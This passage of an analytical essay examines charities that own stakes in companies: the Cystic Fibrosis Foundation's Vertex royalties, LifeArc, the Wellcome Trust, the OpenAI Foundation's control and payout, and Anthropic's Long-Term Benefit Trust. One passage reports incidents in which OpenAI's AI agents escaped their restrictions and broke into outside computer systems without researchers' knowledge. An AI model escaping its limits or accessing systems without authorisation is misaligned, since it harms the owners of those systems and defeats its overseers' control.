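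Until 2020 the foundation still had a financial interest in protecting its right under the $5.8 billion clause. It launched Path to a Cure a year before it sold that right, so the right did not stop it from backing other companies. But the programme was aimed mostly at patients who could not take Vertex's drugs, and helping them would have taken few sales from Vertex. It is unclear whether the foundation would have spent more on Vertex's direct competitors without the right.

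### LifeArc and the Wellcome Trust

LifeArc, formerly MRC Technology, earned its stake by helping to humanise an antibody in 2007, altering it so that the human immune system would tolerate it. The drug company MSD (Merck in the United States) later sold the antibody as the cancer drug Keytruda, and LifeArc received a royalty. BioPharma Dive reported that Keytruda's sales reached $7.2 billion in 2018 and that most of LifeArc's contract and royalty income came from the drug.

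In 2016 LifeArc sold a small part of its royalty interest to the investment firm DRI Capital for $150 million, according to Private Capital Journal (2019). In May 2019 a subsidiary of Canada's national pension fund paid $1.297 billion for a further portion. Covington (2019), the law firm that advised LifeArc, called this the largest sale of single-product royalties by a nonprofit. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's sale was larger but covered several drugs.

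The two charities sold for similar reasons. Each depended heavily on one company's sales, as the Wellcome Trust once had. Selling protects a charity's future work from a failed trial, a rival drug or an expired patent, which is a good reason to sell even if nobody has raised a conflict of interest.

The conflict was much weaker at LifeArc. It supports medical research in general and does not represent people with cancer, so a high price for Keytruda did not set its income against the interests of its own members. Its purpose is also broad enough that it could spend over a billion dollars without changing its mission. That breadth makes a change of mission hard to detect, because if LifeArc moved its money from cancer to dementia after the sale, it could truthfully say that both were within its purpose.

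The Wellcome Trust is the longest-running example. Since selling its last shares in the drug company in 1995, it has lived on a diversified portfolio, now worth more than £35 billion. It spends over £1 billion a year, mostly on health research. It still funds medical research, as Henry Wellcome's will asked, so three decades of great wealth have not displaced that purpose.

Diversifying did not free the Wellcome Trust from every conflict. In 2015 campaigners asked it to sell its fossil-fuel shares because climate change harms health, and it refused. But a trust that owns small parts of many companies loses little when one does badly, so the Wellcome Trust now has much less reason to shield any one company than it did during the dispute over AZT, when it owned three-quarters of Wellcome.

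### Arguments for and against large reserves

The best argument for holding billions in reserve is that drug development is slow and income is unreliable. At the end of 2018 the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation owed $197 million in awards and had agreed to pay a further $157 million for companies' research. A charity that relied on each year's donations would struggle to make such promises. When the pandemic forced the foundation to cancel its fundraising events in 2020, public support fell by a third, but spending rose by 10 percent. In 2022 the foundation lost $711 million on its investments and still spent 5 percent more than the year before.

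A charity can take risks without large reserves, though. Preston Campbell, who succeeded Beall as chief executive, recalled that in the 1980s the foundation committed $10 million to new research programmes with only $400,000 in the bank. Large reserves make such commitments safer, but the foundation signed its contract with Aurora, its most successful bet, long before the windfall.

Critics of large reserves can argue that delay harms patients. Between 2017 and 2023 the foundation's investments returned about 6 percent a year and inflation averaged about 3.5 percent, so a dollar held back for a year bought roughly 2.5 percent more research. That is little compensation for someone who has no effective drug and loses a year. Waiting makes sense only if research will be much more productive later or if there are too few good projects now.

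The foundation could afford to spend faster. If its investments keep earning 6 percent and it keeps drawing about $340 million a year beyond what donors give, as it did in 2023, its reserves would last about 28 years. If it drew twice as much, they would last about nine. Doubling the amount would fund a much larger effort, but that effort might end before a cure arrives. At the current rate, the programme may outlast the patients it is meant to help.

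Whether the foundation should spend its reserves faster depends on whether there is another $340 million a year of worthwhile research to fund. In 2020 it was working with or evaluating more than 50 companies and signed seven new industry agreements. It may have turned the others down because they were weak or because it had set itself a budget, and these figures don't show which. Trial participants are also hard to find, which suggests that money is not the only constraint. The Wellcome Trust has a stronger case for spending slowly because its purpose has no natural end, whereas a charity that wants to cure one disease should be willing to run its reserves down.

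The other dispute is about accountability. Donors covered 38 percent of the foundation's spending in 2017 and 20 percent in 2023. Less than half a percent of its net assets carry conditions set by donors, so its trustees can decide how to use almost all of the money. For example, they had set aside $3.3 billion of the reserves for long-term spending on the mission, then removed that designation at the start of 2018. The change may have been only bookkeeping, but donors had no right to object to it.

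After the sale, public support for the foundation stayed between $108 million and $118 million a year until the pandemic, although some people had feared that donors would leave. It then fell and has not fully recovered. After inflation, the 2024 total was about 40 percent below that of 2014. The windfall may be part of the reason, but so may Trikafta, which made the disease look less urgent to donors.

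The foundation spent $32 million on fundraising in 2023 to raise $87 million, or 37 cents per dollar raised, up from 22 cents in 2017. The net gain of $55 million equalled about 1 percent of its reserves. Beall said in 2014 that the foundation still needed donors and volunteers. Fundraising also has value beyond money, because walks and galas keep thousands of families involved, and those families are the most likely to notice if the foundation neglects its purpose.

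Patients can also hold a charity to account by helping to run it. KC Bryan White had chaired the foundation's council of adults with cystic fibrosis, and by 2024 was chairing its board. A board led by someone from the patient community probably protects patients better than dependence on donors does. Donors may have no connection to the disease and, as the programmes for blind people showed, can steer a charity away from those who need it most.

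### Whether a sale ends the conflict of interest

A royalty sale removes the charity's interest in the drug's price only if the charity sells the entire royalty. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation kept the $5.8 billion clause until 2020, and the proceeds from selling it equalled about 13 percent of the foundation's reserves at the start of that year. An interest that large could matter to any board. LifeArc also sold only portions of its royalty, which reduced its interest in Keytruda's sales but did not necessarily end it.

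Until a charity sells its royalty rights, it still benefits from a high expected drug price. It can avoid this only by selling before the company sets the price, when nobody yet knows whether the drug will work and the rights are worth far less. If the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation had sold in 2008, when Royalty Pharma first approached it, the foundation would have had no stake in Kalydeco's price but much less money for Path to a Cure.

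Outsiders could not have learned of the conflict from the foundation's accounts. The foundation records a royalty when the drug is sold, so its right to future royalties does not appear among its assets. It reported net assets of $598 million at the end of 2013, and 11 months later it sold that right for $3.3 billion. A regulator or donor who wants to know what a charity stands to gain has to ask about its contracts.

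The foundation has also bought new stakes. Its accounts showed no holdings in companies with cystic fibrosis projects at the end of 2019, but holdings worth $27 million at the end of 2020 and $86 million at the end of 2023. In August 2020 it set up an incubator with the venture capital firm Longwood Fund to create such companies. Its research contracts may also entitle it to milestone payments, shares or royalties, and it still received $12.5 million in royalties in 2023.

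The foundation's new stakes are small beside the one it sold. The $86 million is under 2 percent of its net assets, and most of the companies will probably fail. Philanthropy Roundtable's *A Foundation Acts Like a Venture Capitalist, and Scores Big* puts the foundation's total investment in drug companies at $450 million. About $150 million of that went to Vertex, and the other two-thirds produced nothing comparable. But the Vertex stake also looked minor for years, and if one of the new companies develops a gene therapy for every patient, the foundation will again earn more when a drug for its own members costs more.

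The foundation is in a better position to prevent that than it was in 2000. It has billions of dollars, and small biotechnology companies need money, so it could make affordable prices a condition of its investments, as the Gates Foundation does for poor countries. Its public description of these contracts lists what it may receive in return but does not mention price limits.

The sale did not end its relationship with Vertex. The foundation's 2020 report lists Vertex among the companies that gave it at least $100,000. A gift of that size is trivial to an organisation that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but the foundation and Vertex still depend on each other for trials and patient data.

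The sale also did not help people who pay for the drugs. Royalty Pharma now collects the royalty, so it has the same interest in a high price as the charity did, but it has no duty to patients. Selling the whole stake is a good way to protect a charity's judgment, but a price limit in the original contract would protect patients better.

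## The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26 percent of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It appoints all of the company's directors and has the legal power to stop the company from releasing a product. The foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, some 36 times the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's reserves a year earlier. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation had long since sold its royalties, while nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth still depends on the value of one company.

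### From nonprofit to shareholder

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to expand its research. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) lists the features that distinguished this subsidiary from an ordinary start-up: the nonprofit had undisputed control, investors' and employees' returns were capped, and managers had to put safety before profit. The nonprofit was entitled to any profit above the caps, and its ordinary stake was about 2 percent, according to press reports in 2023.

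In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, would run the business. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake and do charitable work in health care, education and science. Lawyers, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees objected. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to make AGI benefit humanity, not to build it.

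They addressed the letter to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered. These officials supervise charities on behalf of the people the charities serve, which in OpenAI's case is all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control after "engagement and prompting" from Jennings and California's Rob Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

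The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

It is hard to judge whether 26 percent was a fair exchange, because the nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above certain caps and OpenAI has not disclosed the details of those caps. The stake was far larger than the $30 billion one reported in the press in January 2025, which would have been 9 to 19 percent of the company, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, according to Transformer's *What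 you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In his view, the nonprofit was selling its claim on a future in which AGI goes well and OpenAI earns trillions.

Delaware hired its own financial adviser to analyse the deal and did not object, which is some evidence that the terms were defensible. But the profit caps would have mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, so the value of what the nonprofit gave up depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks that is.

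### The right to more shares

The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. It receives these shares only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it receives more of them the further the price exceeds that threshold. A tenfold rise over that period requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year. Starting from the $500 billion valuation at closing, the company would have to be worth at least $5 trillion.

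Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better, which could bias its decisions about releasing models. The published terms support only part of this concern. The payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so holding back a model for six months should barely affect it unless a competitor takes the market in the meantime. A warrant does reward risk, because its holder gains if the company's value soars and loses no more than the warrant if it collapses. But the foundation's ordinary shares discourage risk, since they would lose most of their value in a collapse, and they are worth about five times as much as the warrant.

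### What the foundation can decide

The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, that only it holds. Its 26 percent stake consists of separate, ordinary shares, so in principle it could sell them all and still choose the company's directors. The table draws on the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, and on Not For Private Gain's reading of the company's certificate of incorporation.

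| Decision | The foundation's power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | It alone appoints them | Lasts only while it holds the Class N shares, which it may give up |
| Removing directors | Its board can remove them at any time | Other shareholders can also remove directors with a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in 12 months |
| Releasing an AI model | Its safety committee can demand changes or halt the release | An unpublished document from September 2024 sets out the committee's powers |
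| Changing the mission, selling the company or creating new voting shares | The company needs its written approval | It must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of mission |
| Prices, products and lobbying | None, except by replacing directors | The company's directors may weigh profit against the mission |

Shareholders would find it hard to remove a director the foundation wanted to keep. If every share voted and the foundation voted its 26 percent against removal, holders of about 90 percent of the remaining shares would have to vote in favour. This protection weakens as the company issues new shares. If the foundation's holding fell to 15 percent, about 78 percent of the remaining shares would be enough.

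Control rights can also protect managers. Not For Private Gain points out that if the foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their power over its board would mostly shield its managers from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers as a defence against a takeover by Elon Musk.

### The conditions set by Delaware and California

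The most important condition is that the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety or security, and must ignore the "pecuniary interests of stockholders". The foundation is a stockholder, so read literally, the rule covers its income too. A director could not justify approving a dangerous model by saying the profits would pay for medical research. But a director could still argue that curing diseases is part of the mission, which is to benefit all of humanity.

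The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the model satisfies the company's own risk thresholds. Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter chairs the committee, sits on the foundation's board, and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

The company must also report publicly on its mission every year and give the foundation free access to the research, models and staff it reasonably needs. Its senior managers must be available to meet California officials every quarter. The company must follow the OpenAI Charter, in which OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Not For Private Gain welcomed this requirement but noted that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation.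 The certificate does not contain it.

The rule that puts the mission first applies only to safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions in which commercial interests might conflict with the mission, such as lobbying. When OpenAI lobbies on AI regulation, its directors may therefore consider what the regulation would cost shareholders, including the foundation, which is one of the largest.

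### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the restructuring closed, the foundation had eight directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. All but Kolter also sat on the company's board. Hansmann and Thomsen's index of Danish foundations gives a point to those that share no more than two directors with their company, so the OpenAI Foundation would not have earned it. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and advance the mission and commercial success together.

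The overlap between the two boards matters because the same person may have to approve a plan as a company director and then review it for the foundation. California requires yearly training for directors who serve on both boards. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company.

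In July 2026 two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined the boards of both the foundation and the company (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and its safety committee. If nobody has left, nine of the foundation's eleven directors now also sit on the company's board.

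Delaware and California both required the foundation to have, by late October 2026, a second director who serves only on its board. Delaware's wording allows a new director, so Christiano's appointment would meet the requirement as long as he stays off the company's board. California's wording refers to a "current" director as of October 2025. Read literally, it means one of the directors then in office would have had to give up a seat on the company's board, and it is unclear whether anyone has. Christiano may well suit the purpose of the requirement better than a director who had merely left the company's board.

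### How much the foundation has and gives

The New York Times reported on 1 December 2026 that the foundation had become the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the report at length. The figures come from the foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring.

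| | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Money on hand at the start of 2025 | $14 million | – |
| Equity in OpenAI, end of 2025 | $140.2 billion | 84% |
| Rights to further shares, end of 2025 | $26.8 billion | 16% |
| Grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.02% |
| Grant commitments approved in about eight months of 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| Pledge made in October 2025, without dates | $25 billion | 15% |

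The rights to further shares are presumably the warrant, whose value OpenAI had not disclosed at closing. If the foundation still owned 26 percent of the company at the end of 2025, the company was worth about $539 billion, and the shares and rights together were worth about 31 percent of that, well short of the half Mowshowitz thought fair.

Almost all of the 2025 grants went to 208 American nonprofits working in areas such as technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The $25 billion pledge covers health and "AI resilience", which the foundation defines as practical ways to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. The foundation did not say when it would spend the money, but at $1 billion a year the pledge would take 25 years to fulfil.

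In 2026 the foundation promised at least $1 billion in grants over the next year for life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes, according to Claw Times (2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion and paid out hundreds of millions, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report. The OpenAI Foundation says its projects from September involve public data for health, AI forecasting for small farmers, and voice technology that would spread AI's benefits more widely.

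Critics have called these plans self-serving. Not For Private Gain says a biased foundation might avoid safety research that exposes risks in OpenAI's own models, and might respond to unemployment by paying for courses that teach people to use ChatGPT. Grants for AI literacy are similar to those courses, since people who learn to use AI are potential customers. But a charity whose mission is to spread the benefits of AI would probably fund AI literacy even if it owned no shares. Grants for research that finds faults in OpenAI's products would be better evidence of independence, because they could cost the company money.

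### The 5 percent rule

The 5 percent minimum payout for American private foundations would be about $8.4 billion a year on $167 billion. That is roughly 200 times what the OpenAI Foundation granted in 2025 and more than eight times the commitments it approved in 2026.

The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because tax law classes it as a public charity, despite its name. Some commentators speculated that the restructuring had made it a private foundation. This was understandable, since public charities typically depend on many donors, and the 2024 tax filing of OpenAI's nonprofit shows only $4,433 in contributions, down from $5 million the year before. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why the foundation still qualifies as a public charity and considers what would follow if it did not.

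Reclassification would force the foundation to spend and would also subject it to the 1969 limit on business holdings. If its 26 percent stake counted in full, the excess over the permitted 20 percent would have been worth about $32 billion at the end of 2025. The 10 percent tax on that excess would be $3.2 billion, and the 200 percent tax for failing to sell it would be about $65 billion. The excess could be far larger, because only the Class N shares elect the company's directors, and the tax authority might count them as nearly all of the votes.

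A change of tax status would require the foundation to give up much of the control that lets its safety committee halt a release. People who want it to spend faster while keeping control should therefore prefer a voluntary payout target, or one that the attorneys general negotiate.

In 2025 the foundation granted 0.02 percent of its year-end wealth. That ratio is an unfair measure of its generosity, because it had received the wealth only nine weeks before the year ended, in shares that do not trade on any exchange. It gave away almost three times what it had on hand when the year began. Even a private foundation would have had until the end of 2026 to meet its payout requirement for 2025.

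The 2026 figures are a better test, and they are still low. The foundation's commitments of a billion dollars equal 0.6 percent of its wealth at the start of the year, and it had paid out less than that. A new grant-maker needs time to hire staff and find good projects, so the 2026 rate doesn't show that the foundation is hoarding. That explanation would be much weaker if the foundation still gave away less than 1 percent a year in 2028.

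To pay out $8.4 billion a year, the foundation would also have to sell shares, about 6 percent of its equity in the first year, probably at a discount. It would be looking for buyers while OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion, a target OpenAI lowered after investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The foundation's sales would add more than 40 percent to the shares on offer. Directors who sit on both boards would have to decide whether the charity's grants or the company's fundraising came first.

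### Whether the charity and the company succeed together

Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, argued in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the business and the foundation would both advance the mission, and that the foundation now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received large sums only after investors had reached their caps. It now holds shares that it can sell whenever it finds a buyer, which is an advantage if the money is most useful early. Before the deal closed, OpenAI also promised that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the company, and they have since grown.

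Taylor went further when he wrote that the company's legal form "ensures the company's mission and commercial success advance together". A public benefit corporation has to consider its mission, but its legal form doesn't make the mission profitable. If the two always advanced together, Delaware and California would have had no reason to forbid directors to consider shareholders' interests in safety decisions. The claim holds when OpenAI sells a useful and harmless product, but not when a model is profitable and dangerous, which is the situation the safety committee exists to handle.

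OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the foundation still owned 26 percent at that valuation, a decision that reduced the company's value by 1 percent would cost the foundation $3.25 billion, more than three times what it approved in grants in 2026.

Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, formed after OpenAI explored ending the nonprofit's control. One of its leaders, Orson Aguilar, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the big question was whether the OpenAI Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The publication noted that much of the foundation's wealth exists on paper. Not For Private Gain asked for a new nonprofit director with relevant expertise, a chief executive independent of the company and full-time staff for the safety committee. It argued that part-time directors cannot realistically oversee a company with thousands of employees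 by themselves.

The foundation could also diversify, so that its grants depended less on OpenAI's fortunes and it had less financial reason to avoid a costly safety decision. Unlike the Hershey trustees in 2002, it could do this without giving up control, by selling ordinary shares and keeping its Class N shares. It would then resemble the nonprofit that holds the special share in Cafédirect.

Selling has drawbacks too. If the foundation had sold a tenth of its stake at closing, it would have raised about $13 billion at most. At the valuation OpenAI now seeks, those shares could be worth up to $32.5 billion, depending on how many new shares the company has issued since. The foundation would also have fewer votes to protect its directors from other shareholders. These are reasons to sell gradually, but they don't justify keeping everything in one company. A charity that expects AI to transform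 the economy could sell some of its shares and invest in many other companies that would benefit.

Diversifying would not solve the problem of shared directors. Even if the foundation owned no ordinary shares, its board would still include the company's chief executive, and most of its members would still owe duties to the company. Independent directors would help more than diversification with safety decisions, but less with the grants.

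### Has the foundation ever acted against the company's interest?

The clearest case came before the restructuring, in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Reuters reported that investors were considering a lawsuit. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The dismissal counts against Weissman's claim that the nonprofit never tried to impose itself on the company, but Altman's return supports his broader point that its control is weak in practice. The episode is an imperfect test because the board accused Altman of a lack of candour, not of putting profit before safety.

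Christiano's appointment has been the best evidence of independence since October 2025, because a board that cared only about the share price would have been unlikely to choose him. He helped develop a key method for training AI models with human feedback while working at OpenAI, which he left in 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and said developers should slow down where necessary.

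Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's board is weaker evidence than a decision would be. He joined after a series of incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their restrictions and broke into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). A company under such scrutiny has a commercial reason to recruit a respected critic. Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

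Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by then, according to a Ukrainian report, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). It is unclear whether his committee has ever stopped a release that the company's executives wanted. California's agreement does not require the committee to publish its decisions, and a company may hold back a model for its own reasons, so a delay alone would not show that the committee was responsible. Not For Private Gain hopes the attorneys general will require a written record of how the committee reaches each important decision. Publishing even a short summary of each decision would make it much easier to tell whether the foundation uses its power.

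### The planned listing and the lawsuits

OpenAI has postponed its plans to sell shares to the public. In September 2026 Altman said that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public". Garfinkle (2026), who reported the remark in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, wrote that the state of the markets was not the reason. In *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, Estrada (2026) linked the delay to concerns about safety. If safety was the reason, OpenAI put off a commercial goal for the sake of its mission. But Altman announced the delay as the company's chief executive, and it is unclear what part the foundation played.

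By 1 December OpenAI was planning a listing in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes. It had also cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. On a 26 percent holding, the lower valuation would reduce the value of the foundation's shares by $39 billion, more than its entire $25 billion pledge.

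A stock-market listing would make it much easier for the foundation to sell shares, and so to pay out more and diversify. It would also bring in public shareholders, who would expect growth and could drive down the share price by selling if a release were halted. Not For Private Gain suspects that plans for a listing already influenced the restructuring. OpenAI had once promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI itself. The new structure dropped that promise, which the group thinks would have been hard to reconcile with a listing.

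The restructuring has also led to litigation, in which OpenAI sent subpoenas to nonprofit critics, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Parties to a lawsuit may legitimately seek evidence from outsiders, but a subpoena may be expensive for a small charity to answer and may discourage it from criticising OpenAI again. California's agreement states that it does not determine anyone's rights in other cases, so the state's decision not to object does not protect OpenAI from private claims.

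Members of the public generally cannot sue to make a charity follow its mission. If the foundation neglected its duties, the attorneys general of California and Delaware would be mainly responsible for enforcing them, and could take it to court.

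## Anthropic's trust, its Public Benefit Fund and its founders' pledges

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, gives control and money to different bodies. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of the seven directors and has no claim on the profits. A separate Public Benefit Fund holds non-voting shares worth about $70 billion at the price of Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, both appoints OpenAI's directors and owns about a quarter of the company's shares.

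### The five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before listing on Nasdaq, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share; together 49.9 percent of the general vote |
| F | The seven founders, through a joint company | None | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
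| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners; the Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |

Shareholders decide most matters by general vote, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' single share carries 50.1 percent of that vote however much stock Anthropic issues, so the founders win whenever they agree. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If most of the founders cannot agree, their share's votes split in the same proportions as the ordinary shares. The founders'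 share expires once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together their shares make up roughly a tenth of the company. They could give away nearly all of that stock and keep their 50.1 percent of the votes. At most companies, a founder who gives shares to charity also gives up votes, and may keep the shares for that reason.

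When Anthropic listed, outside investors lost the right to elect one director through their preferred shares, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The founders control the general vote that now fills that seat.

### Trustees without shares

Shareholders can normally elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have strong reasons to put shareholders first. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 explanation of the trust's design, contrasts shareholders with the general public, which has no contract with the company and no way to charge it for the risks it imposes. Anthropic expected AI to bring such outsiders unprecedentedly large harms and benefits. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, but that status gives the public no way to make them do so.

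Anthropic created a shareholder with a public purpose, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has the same purpose as the company, to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a description by the trust's legal designers, calls this arrangement an addition to the ordinary public benefit corporation.

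Four of the trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic listed. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in the six months before the listing.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Trustees now pick their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the board, and serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Only Shah remains of the original five. According to a note on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another LessWrong post, Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with the policy work of RAND, the research organisation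 he led, and Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### What the trustees can do, and what they have done

The trustees' main power is to choose and remove directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. Both accounts can be right, because the trustees could replace directors who supported a decision with others who opposed it. Replacing directors would take time, however, so the trustees might act too late to stop a model release, which can happen in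 a day.

It is also unclear who makes the final decision on a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions. A committee of OpenAI's foundation has a written power to halt a release, but Anthropic's trustees have no equivalent.

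Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. The notice gives trustees a chance to act through their directors, but not a veto.

The known uses of the trust's powers are all appointments. In April 2026 the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. They had also elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and loops infers by elimination that they elected Chris Liddell. Their fourth director, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October.

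That vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking ties. For about five months, the trust had the right to a board majority but did not have one. The trustees could have filled the seat at any time, so the delay is evidence of how urgently they wanted a majority, though they may have been looking for a good candidate. According to Zinner, one of the trust's four seats also requires additional approval, so the trustees' choice for that seat is not entirely free.

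That the trustees have not dismissed any directors does not prove that the trust is weak. Directors who know they can be removed may behave accordingly, without outsiders seeing it. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation had resisted its managers' merger talks long before it forced out directors in 2025, and there is no public example of Anthropic's trustees resisting management in a similar way.

The trustees also advise the company's leaders and comment on its progress. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary by the trust. In her foreword, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". A commentary that the trustees published separately, on their own timetable, would address that concern better than one at the back of the company's own report.

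### Who can overrule the trustees

From the beginning, Anthropic allowed shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agreed. It called this a "failsafe" for an experimental structure, and made the required majority rise as the trust gained power. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the trust's lawyers wrote that the failsafe also protects shareholders' interests. The post argued that the trust might have little real power if shareholders could easily meet the threshold, which Anthropic had not published.

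*Source Check*, a machine-written fact check by Longterm Wiki, describes two ways to amend the trust's powers that applied from November 2025 under the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. One required holders of 85 percent of the voting power, and the other required the support of 75 percent of the founders' voting stock. By September 2026, Anthropic had rewritten the certificate. The new version let shareholders convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several share classes. The author loops concluded that any power to override the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

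Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders already control the general vote, so they would need only the employees' agreement. This explains much of the purpose of the Class E shares, which carry no economic rights and give employees a vote only on certain protections.

The protection employees offer depends on whom they would support. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the staff revolted. They had worked with Altman daily and hardly knew the board. Anthropic's staff also know their founders better than they know four trustees with full-time jobs elsewhere, and many of them own stock. But many people joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety. If the trustees explained publicly that the founders were ignoring a serious danger,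 the employees might refuse to go along, though this safeguard would be weaker if the dispute stayed private.

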